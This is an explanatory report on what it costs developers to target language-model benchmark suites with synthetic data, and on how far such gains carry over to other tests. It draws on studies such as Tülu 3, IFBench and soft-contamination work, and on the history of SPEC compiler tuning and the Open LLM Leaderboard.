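A large Hugging Face project gives a basis for estimating the cost. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers, producing 1.35 billion examples with an average of 360 tokens each, or 486 billion tokens in total. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote about 33.1 million tokens an hour on one H100 processor, compared with about 1.1 million for a 70-billion-parameter model in an earlier project.

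Suppose a developer wants 100,000 examples of that length from the larger model and rents processors at $3 an hour, the top of the range that Rank and colleagues give for PostTrainBench:

100,000 × 360 = 36 million tokens

36 million ÷ 1.1 million per hour ≈ 33 hours

33 hours × $3 ≈ $98

With the smaller model, the same number of tokens would cost about $3. These figures assume that every example is usable and nobody checks the answers. If the larger model answers each question four more times as a check, and each attempt is as long as the original example, the developer pays for five times as many tokens. Rejected examples raise the cost further.

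The table's rejection rates are based on figures from *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which describes a system that builds small models for phones. Only 3% of the system's synthetic examples for extracting information from biomedical text passed quality control, and only 24% of those for labelling names by narrow categories. More than 60% passed for every other task.

| Share of examples that pass | Tokens written | Processor hours | Cost of 100,000 usable examples |
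|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no answer checks | 36 million | 33 | $98 |
| 100% | 180 million | 164 | $490 |
| 60% | 300 million | 273 | $820 |
| 24% | 750 million | 682 | $2,050 |
| 3% | 6 billion | 5,455 | $16,400 |

The estimate is rough. Solutions ten times as long would cost about ten times as much, and a developer that pays a commercial provider for a stronger teacher would face different prices. A small teacher can be enough for simple rewriting. When Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematics problems, data from the 1-billion-parameter model trained slightly better models than data from the 27-billion-parameter one. But a teacher that has to solve difficult new problems needs to be good at solving them.

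Strict filtering isn't always worthwhile either. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematics examples from each of two small teacher models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen 3's examples had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. The SmolLM2 data still produced better models, apparently because it was more varied. In a sample of 10,000, more than three quarters of Qwen 3's examples began with the word "Problem".

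Testing whether the new data works can cost more than writing it. The first stage of training for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 32 processors six hours, which comes to $576 at $3 per processor hour. Another 100,000 examples of average length would lengthen the run by about a tenth, adding roughly $60. But the developer has to repeat the whole run to see how a different mixture affects the other components. For the 70-billion-parameter version, each repetition takes 3,200 processor hours and costs $9,600, almost 12 times the cost of writing the examples if 60% of them pass.

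Lambert and colleagues began with cheaper trials, training separate models on data for one skill each. This gave them a rough upper limit for each test, and they then combined the data that had worked best. A developer can do the same for a new component, but only a combined run will show the interference between skills.

### Cheap and expensive components to imitate

Autodata instructs its agents to write questions that each ask for exactly one thing and have an answer that fits in one sentence and that software can compare with a reference. Tests in this format are cheap to imitate. Many short-answer components fit it, but AA-Briefcase, which uses long office projects, does not.

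Even within instruction following, some constraints are harder to imitate because a program can't check them. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, using code to check constraints such as length and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge content and style. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, the model scored 72 when trained with both, 59 without the judge, and 73 without the code checks. Replacing the judge with a 72-billion-parameter model lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. A developer that targets such a component has to find a good judge and pay to run it on every attempt.

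Specialist work raises the cost at almost every step. *GRADS* (2026) describes synthetic tasks based on real records from software projects, cybersecurity exercises and a particle physics experiment at CERN. The physics records alone came to about 5,900 files, including internal analysis notes that an outside developer might not be able to get. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and judged the tasks. Each task's difficulty was measured by having an agent with specialist tools attempt it in up to 25 turns and scoring the answer against a rubric written for that task.

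Seeds can also be scarce. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that difficult items are less likely to appear in training data because specialists write them in controlled settings and distribute them less widely. For long tasks in simulated software, a developer may also have to buy the environment, which costs about $20,000 per cloned website.

### Practice on the IFEval list

A developer can gain many points on IFEval while spending little on preparing for it. To measure how much of the gain would remain if the constraints changed, Lambert and colleagues wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD, with the same structure but 52 constraints that IFEval lacks, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. They did not look at its results while developing their models. They also held out DeepMind Mathematics, which covers 56 categories of problem, as a check on gains in MATH, a set of competition problems.

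The table gives percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after the first stage of training, with and without two parts of its data.

| Training data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD (held out) | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

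The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19.2 points but left the held-out score almost unchanged. The data included mathematics and code as well as examples written for IFEval's constraints, but those examples are the most likely cause of such a large gain. Lambert and colleagues concluded that their choice of data had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that it suited the test's constraints more than the general skill of following instructions.

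The mathematics data raised the MATH score by 8 points and the held-out test score by 9, which supports the claim that practice aimed at a test can teach a real skill. The data combined persona problems with large public collections, so it was far more varied than 25 types of constraint.

Later training on preferences between pairs of answers was less successful in mathematics, raising the MATH score from 31.5 to 42.0 but the DeepMind Mathematics score only from 32.3 to 33.0. Lambert and colleagues blame formatting for most of the difference. The model had learned to write in LaTeX, the typesetting language that MATH often requires. It also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where this often disrupted its reasoning and kept the scoring software from finding its answers.

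The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. The 58-point gap is weaker evidence about overfitting than the comparison of training data, because some of the new constraints are harder, such as one that requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

### Practice on a wider list

Many models did well on IFEval's constraints and badly on others. By 2025, some models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

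Pyatkin and colleagues then tried to teach the skill more broadly. They wrote 29 further constraints, each with a program to check it, and added them to IFEval's 25. They attached these constraints to ordinary requests, often several at a time, to make 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for obeying the constraints. The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already had preference training. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of GPT-4 Turbo.

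| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training with a second reward for answer quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The wider list raised the IFBench score by 19 points even though none of the training constraints appear in that test, so practice can teach something more general than the listed constraints. *VerIF* also found gains on constraint types outside its own five training categories. But IFBench was not wholly independent of the training, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose training constraints to teach skills that models lacked, including copying and counting, which IFBench also tests.

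Gains from this training can be specific to the constraints and numbers used. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on IFEval's constraints but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, it did worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked at least as well as training on the exact range. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the 29 new ones raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench.

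The preparation also hurt performance on ordinary requests. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, and scores for school mathematics and academic knowledge fell by one or two. One user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and listed words that the answer had to contain. The trained model kept repeating those words and never solved the problem. Adding a reward for answer quality repaired most of the damage, but the model then kept only 4.5 of the 19 points it had gained on IFBench. That run lasted 1,100 steps instead of about 2,000, which may account for part of the difference.

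This training took about a day on eight processors, or up to $576 at the earlier rate of $3 an hour per processor. A developer preparing for IFBench after IFEval could reuse the ordinary requests and the training software, and would mainly need new constraints and programs to check them. The developer wouldn't need a teacher model to write example answers. Teachers were unreliable here anyway. On prompts with up to five constraints, the best of five large models obeyed every constraint only 26% of the time, and most of those successes were on prompts with just one constraint.

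### The same arithmetic in another setting

Training on synthetic examples can raise a model's mathematics score without teaching skills that carry over to a changed version of the test. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Thankaraj and colleagues use the term "benchmaxxing" for training on synthetic examples that are close to a benchmark but don't include its items. They compared this with training directly on test items, using models of several sizes.

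Their Inflation Score measures how much the added data widens the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on a held-out set that demands similar ability:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark training without and with the extra data. Suppose a model scores 60 on the benchmark and 58 on the held-out set without the data, and 75 on the benchmark and 63 on the held-out set with it. The gap grows from 2 points to 12, so the Inflation Score is 10. The other 5 points of the 15-point benchmark gain also appear on the held-out set.

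The same formula gives different results for the two kinds of data in Tülu 3. It gives (72.8 − 17.6) − (53.6 − 18.0) = 19.6 for the persona data, using IFEval and IFEval-OOD, and −1.0 for the mathematics data, using MATH and DeepMind Mathematics. These values are approximate because Lambert and colleagues did not match the held-out tests for difficulty.

Synthetic practice can inflate scores as much as training on the test set does, and that inflation can be large. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), small models trained on data containing a single copy of the MATH test did better than the limit their scaling curve predicted for clean data with unlimited computing.

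To test whether training on synthetic data had taught models general reasoning, Thankaraj and colleagues rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of the solutions but changes the setting. For example, a problem about a baker boxing muffins might become one about a machine packing bolts, with the same calculations in the same order. These models did substantially worse on the rewritten problems, which suggests that they had partly learned shortcuts tied to GSM8K's usual settings.

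*GSM-SEM* (2026) offers some evidence that any added difficulty in understanding rewritten problems doesn't fully explain the lower scores on them. It used a different method to change the meaning of GSM problems while keeping their answers, and the scores of 14 leading models fell. The same method caused no drop on NLR-BIRD, a non-mathematical test released in November 2025. If rewriting alone made problems harder, scores on NLR-BIRD should have fallen too, although the two kinds of task may differ in other ways.

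*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* reports contrary evidence. It divided a synthetic dataset into examples that resembled GSM8K items and those that did not, then trained a model on each part. The gains on GSM8K were nearly identical, so closeness to the benchmark did not explain them. But the paper measured resemblance by text similarity, which can miss what the examples teach. It also measured the gains on GSM8K itself, so it can't show whether they would hold in a different setting.

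Thankaraj and colleagues detected this specialised training better, though imperfectly, by comparing gradients than by comparing the meaning of texts. A gradient is the change to a model's parameters that a training example or test item would produce. If a synthetic example and a test item produce similar changes, training on the example may help with the item even when the wording is different. An audit of 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found patterns similar to those in the experiments.

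An audit for leaked items is less help here. The audit in *CleanScore* (2026) estimated contamination at +0.187 for models trained on a leaked test set and −0.012 for models trained only on the legitimate training split. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded copies of some test items can raise scores on other items from the same test, so holding out some of a component's items may not expose the problem.

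A developer who wants to know whether practice has taught a model a broader skill needs a second test for each component, with different content or settings. For IFEval-OOD, this meant writing 52 constraints and having people check that each suited its prompt. A developer who cares only about rank can skip this expense, so inflating a score costs less than verifying an improvement.

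## Do gains on one component carry over to the others?

If one mathematics dataset raises scores on four components, the developer pays for only that dataset, but if it raises scores on only one, the developer must also pay for data for the other three. The argument that breadth makes targeting expensive therefore depends on little carrying over between components. The argument that later components get cheaper depends partly on gains carrying over, and the claim that targeting builds a better model holds only if gains also extend to tests outside the suite.

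### Correlated scores don't show transfer

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 base models and tests ranging from common sense to coding. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that each capture the most of what remains. The first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

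Later work gives similar figures. A single factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 79.4% among leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, where 1 means identical rankings.

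None of this shows what happens to the other scores when a developer trains for one test. Children's height and vocabulary correlate because both grow with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. For language models, size and training compute play much the same role as age. Reduced to one factor, the account that Ruan and colleagues give is

result on test *i* ≈ γᵢ × S

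S ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

S is the model's general capability, γᵢ is how strongly test *i* depends on it, and θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models turns compute into capability. Targeting can be added as an extra term, tᵢ, for points gained only on test *i*:

result on test *i* ≈ γᵢ × S + tᵢ

Training aimed at one test raises scores on all of them if it raises S, but only on the targeted test if it raises only tᵢ. Scores on different tests can be highly correlated in either case. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on each of two tests. The middle model's developer then targets one test and gains 8 points there and none on the other. The correlation between the two tests falls only from 1 to about 0.91. If all three developers gain 8 points on that test alone, the correlation stays at 1.

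Compute seems to account for much of the common factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks. The leading factor explained only 39% of the variation, but its correlation with the logarithm of model size was about 0.8. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart raises correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

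Psychologists developed factor models to study people, so these methods don't account for parameter count. Researchers who apply them to language models therefore tend to mistake size for a capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) modeled size explicitly and let it influence several separate capabilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on held-out tasks better than an approach that ignored measurement error.

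The smaller factors may be better evidence of what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a borderline second factor that separates models good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Finding out whether a gain carries over, though, requires training a model for one test and measuring it on others.

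### From one half of a test to the other

Transfer is easiest to find between items of the same test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues trained models on semantic duplicates of test items, which have the same underlying problem or logical structure as the original but different wording. Learning to solve the duplicate is therefore enough to solve the original. For example, MBPP, a test of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

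Such duplicates are hard to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. No single filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

They then split each of three tests in half and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards they tested the model on the original items of both halves. A model that had merely memorised answers would improve only on the half it had seen. A related control test showed whether the gains went further:

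- **MuSR** consists of murder mysteries. Its control was True Detective, another set of mysteries.
- **ZebraLogic** consists of logic puzzles in which clues determine who owns what. Its control was ARC-Challenge, the school science test.
- **MBPP** had HumanEval, another test of short Python functions, as its control.

The table gives percentage scores. For MuSR it shows the most heavily altered duplicates, and for ZebraLogic the paraphrased ones.

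| Test | Training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
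| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or on semantic duplicates (rewritten stories). The test's makers generated every story from a tree of facts about suspects, means, motives and opportunities, so the model may have learned how these mysteries work. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the items the model had seen, while semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points.

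Semantic duplicates did little to improve accuracy on ZebraLogic. When the researchers combined paraphrasing with shuffled clues and new categories, accuracy fell by more than 8 points on both halves. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained exact copies of about half the test's items, which means much of the "unseen" half was not new to the model.

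Training on text that only resembled the test items produced no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score from 36.9 to 22.9. A developer who wants the within-test gain therefore has to reproduce the problems' structure as well as their subject.

Spiesberger and colleagues call gains "shallow generalization" when they reach a test's unseen items but not related tests. The controls give only weak support for the claim that the gains don't reach related tests. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is no strong reason to expect logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval was the only control that tested the same skill at a level the model could manage, and the semantic duplicates raised the model's score on it by 11.7 points.

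A further experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. From the MBPP data, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the comparison model's score fell, and the two versions had been level after five passes.

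Each item had duplicates at a natural rate, but all 125 items had them at once, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training data. Olmo 3's data contains no natural duplicates of MuSR, and a test whose problems are less common than simple Python exercises may have far fewer. However, a developer could easily make 500 examples on purpose. Such transfer also means that a publisher adds little to the cost of targeting a component by adding more items of the same kind.

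### Between tests of the same skill

The HumanEval result suggests that one set of coding exercises can help with two coding components. The earlier results on synthetic data were mixed. Tülu 3's mathematics training carried over to a second mathematics test, but its IFEval training did not carry over to new constraints, and models trained on school problems did worse on Factory-GSM.

A shared label such as "mathematics" or "instruction following" is therefore a poor guide to transfer. Two short Python tests share a language, an answer format and many standard techniques, but a ban on commas and a requirement to use emojis have little in common, even though both test instruction following. Earlier data saves the developer work if it covers what a new component requires. Otherwise, the component still needs its own examples, even if the earlier data belongs to the same category.

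### Mathematics training and other skills

Mathematics is a popular target because software can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics often did not carry over to other skills. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions.

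Because the models in that comparison also differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on the same mathematics problems. The imitation version learned from correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. The reinforcement learning version generated its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | Skill | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
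|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
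| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Recognising false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

For a developer targeting these twelve tests with equal weights, the choice of method would matter more than the size of the mathematics gain. Imitation raised the four mathematics scores by an average of 22 points and reinforcement learning by 26. But imitation raised the mean over all twelve tests by only 4 points, compared with 18 for reinforcement learning, because it lowered the average score on the other eight.

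The size of the positive transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues summarise it with a Transferability Index:

index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics tests

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a low starting score can produce a very large one. The reinforcement learning model has an index of about 80 for the other reasoning tests (science, coding, planning and medicine). Without ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, the index would be about 15. A base model may score as low as 10.7 partly because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and imitation raised the ACPBench score just as much. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in coding are better evidence that something beyond format carried over.

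Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how far each moves the model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. Their measure of internal change fits this explanation for mathematics, where it is 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for imitation. It fits poorly for the four tests that need little reasoning, where the two values are nearly the same (36.9 and 38.2) but the scores differ greatly.

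Both models trained only on mathematics. A commercial developer would mix in conversation and instruction data, which should prevent much of the damage from imitation. The cost of interference includes that data and the trial runs needed to balance the mixture.

### Chat preferences and academic knowledge

A similar experiment tested whether data from a popular leaderboard helps elsewhere. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

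| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. The experiment shows that this data did not improve the score on a second component. It is weaker evidence that the model was no better at chat outside the Arena, because nobody would expect practice with user requests to teach the law and chemistry that MMLU tests. Requests collected on another service would have been a better held-out test.

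Some of the gain may also come from repetition. Of the December 2024 requests that Singh and colleagues received from the Arena, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A test can therefore allow the same kind of transfer as MuSR's two halves even when the public continually supplies its questions. However, the returns from adding Arena data fell quickly. The first 30%, about 50,000 of the 166,000 examples, added 19 points, while the next 66,000 or so added 7.

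### Transfer that works in one direction

Preparing a model for one group of tests can improve its scores on another, even if preparing for the second group lowers its scores on the first. Kim and colleagues found this when they switched which tests their word-frequency filter targeted. They used the filter to select web text for either seven tests of science and common sense or three other tests (BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA), then trained 3.3-billion-parameter models on each selection and on randomly chosen text. The table gives average percentage scores.

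| Web collection | Text chosen for | Seven tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | The seven | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| DCLM | The three | 61.3 | 59.6 |
| DCLM | Random text | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | The seven | 64.6 | 53.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | The three | 61.1 | 54.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Random text | 62.8 | 52.6 |

The choice of target made little difference on the three tests. Text chosen for the seven brought most of the gain that text chosen for the three did, although all these gains were below 2 points. The choice mattered more on the seven, where text chosen for them raised the score by 3.3 points over random text with DCLM and 1.8 with FineWeb-Edu, while text chosen for the three lowered it by 1.7 points with either collection.

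Kim and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that any text resembling a benchmark helps with all benchmarks. But shared vocabulary doesn't explain the direction of the effect. Text chosen for the three tests hurt the seven, even though, by Kim and colleagues' measure, the word frequencies of a held-out group containing the three tests and CommonsenseQA approximate those of the seven better than the seven's approximate the group's.

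The saving from transfer depends on which components a developer targets first, even when the final list is the same. A developer who has already prepared for the seven would have little reason to spend more on the three, but one who started with the three would still need new text for the seven and might have to replace some of the text already chosen.

Interference can also affect mainly one component. Most of the drop in held-out scores that Kim and colleagues found with BETR came from LAMBADA, where scores were 10 to 19 points lower than with random text. The other three held-out scores stayed within 2.3 points of their random-text results. A developer might repair such a drop by adding training text for that one test instead of rebalancing everything.

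### How shared skills change the bill

An invented example shows how much the mix of skills can matter. Suppose a component costs 10 units to target alone. If the developer has already prepared for a component that requires the same skill, transfer reduces the cost to 4. A component that requires a new skill gets no such saving and causes 2 units of repair work elsewhere, so it costs 12. The total for twelve components, leaving out setup, is then:

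| Composition of the suite | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One skill, twelve components | 10 + 11 × 4 | 54 |
| Four skills, three components each | 10 + 3 × 12 + 8 × 4 | 78 |
| Twelve skills, one component each | 10 + 11 × 12 | 142 |

All three suites have the same number of components, but targeting the last suite costs more than two and a half times as much as targeting the first. If gains carry over within each test, as they did on MuSR, doubling the number of items in every component would hardly change the totals. Reinforcement learning that also improves coding and science would lower the cost of adding another skill, while careless imitation could raise that cost well above 12.

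The skills in this example are groups of tests that call for the same preparation, and a publisher can't identify them from a table of correlations. Two components may rank models almost identically because larger models do better on both, yet each may need its own training data. A publisher who drops one of them as redundant could make the suite less work to target while barely changing how it ranks models.

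## What developers have done with suites of known tests

Computer makers prepared for public test suites long before AI developers did. In the late 1980s, a few industry representatives formed the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) because vendors were comparing workstations on programs that nobody had properly standardised.

### SPEC's first suite and matrix300

*Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (Case, 1992) describes SPEC's first suite, which came out in October 1989 and had ten programs, including a circuit simulator and a compiler. Each program's score was its running time on a reference computer divided by its running time on the vendor's machine. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product). Vendors chose their own compiler, the software that translates a program into processor instructions, and a better compiler makes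 programs run faster on the same machine.

One component, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. According to the textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, it spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, so several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed it up. The technique, called blocking, rearranges the calculation to work on small pieces of a matrix. The pieces fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, so the processor spends less time waiting for data. On an IBM Powerstation 550, the enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster. It also sped up nasa7, which uses similar operations, but had essentially no effect on the other eight programs.

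A ninefold gain on one of ten programs multiplies the geometric mean by 9^(1/10), a rise of about 25%. In December 1991 SPEC gave the six floating-point programs, which work mainly with decimal numbers, their own score. The same gain on one of those six multiplied that score by 9^(1/6), a rise of 44%.

SPEC replaced the suite in January 1992. The new one had 20 programs, 14 of them floating-point, so a ninefold gain on one of those 14 raised the floating-point score by only 17%. SPEC dropped matrix300, though other programs still multiplied matrices. It also moved all input data into separate files, because matrix300 had carried its data in its own code, which let an aggressive compiler do most of the computation before the program ran. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower in floating point on the new suite than on the old one. Eight months later, vendors were still quoting scores from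 the 1989 suite, which were usually higher.

Some experts didn't regard the matrix300 gains as cheating. Case calls this kind of optimisation legitimate and useful in many settings, but objects that matrix300 had too much weight in the overall score. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, distinguishes benchmarks that compiler writers make "frenzied efforts" to crack from those that ordinary compiler progress ruins, and puts matrix300 in the second group. Both accounts can be right, since a company could buy a generally useful tool for its effect on one test. But a customer whose work resembled the other eight programs gained almost nothing from the tool.

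A compiler can apply a transformation to one program in a suite and leave the rest alone. IBM used special compiler settings only for matrix300 and nasa7, so there was almost no interference with the other programs. A language model uses the same parameters for every component of a suite, so interference is harder to avoid.

### The Intel compiler in 2024

Rule 1.4 of SPEC CPU 2017 encourages optimisations that help a wide range of programs. In February 2024, SPEC began attaching a note to results obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number of results at more than 2,600.

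The note concerned a program called xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC ruled that the compiler had used advance knowledge of the program's code and data to perform an optimisation with "narrow applicability". SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but kept the old ones in its database with the note attached.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates the effect by comparing two servers with processors of nearly the same design. The older server used the compiler with the optimisation, while the newer one had slightly faster processors and a compiler without it. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs in the integer score but markedly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome concludes that the optimisation had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. If only one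 of the ten programs changed, it would have to run about 63% faster to raise their geometric mean by 5%.

Neither SPEC nor Intel published what the optimisation cost to develop, but Intel paid for it only once, and it raised the scores of thousands of systems. That helps explain why a gain of a few percent was worth having. If a developer can reuse the work on many products, even the small gain from one component of a broad suite may cover the cost.

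In both cases, vendors had tuned for the components where a narrow change brought a large gain. This shows that they didn't need to tune for the whole suite, not that doing so would have taken too much work. Broad targeting may also be more common than the record suggests, because people noticed these optimisations when one result stood out from the rest, and a compiler tuned equally well for every program would have produced no outlier.

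SPEC replaced its first suite after 27 months. The 2017 suite has lasted much longer, and a result published by SPEC (2025) shows that vendors were still using it in December 2025. That result used a 2024 compiler, newer than the versions SPEC had objected to. SPEC could repair its ranking by excluding one optimisation because vendors must disclose the compiler they use. A leaderboard that accepts finished language models has no comparable record of how each developer prepared them.

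### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started its leaderboard for open models to stop developers from choosing flattering test conditions. According to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, one of its teams had found published results nearly impossible to reproduce. Scores came without code, and developers had often used prompts or settings that gave their own model the best chance. The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions in the same way. It launched in the summer of 2023 and quickly became the standard ranking for open models, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, an interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier.

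The first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard eventually had six components: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Within about a year, Hugging Face had tested more than 7,500 models. Some users submitted many variants at once, and some entries near the top had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Merging combines the parameters of existing models without another training run, so an entrant could make many attempts with little computation.

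In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced five of the six components outright and exchanged MMLU for a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It gave three reasons:

- **Saturation.** Models had reached ordinary human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC.
- **Contamination.** Some newer models appeared to have trained on test data or on very similar data. Hugging Face singled out GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which some public collections of instruction data included.
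- **Errors.** Researchers had found wrong answers in MMLU. The GSM8K software also stopped reading a reply at a colon, which cost wordy models many points.

Only the second reason involves targeting, and Hugging Face's definition covers both training on the test set and training on the test task. An entrant who used one of those instruction collections may not have known that it contained benchmark data. Developers probably prepared for more than the two named tests, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced newer models' advantage on MMLU to preparation too. That advantage was almost three times as large on GSM8K, however, so developers don't seem to have prepared equally for every component.

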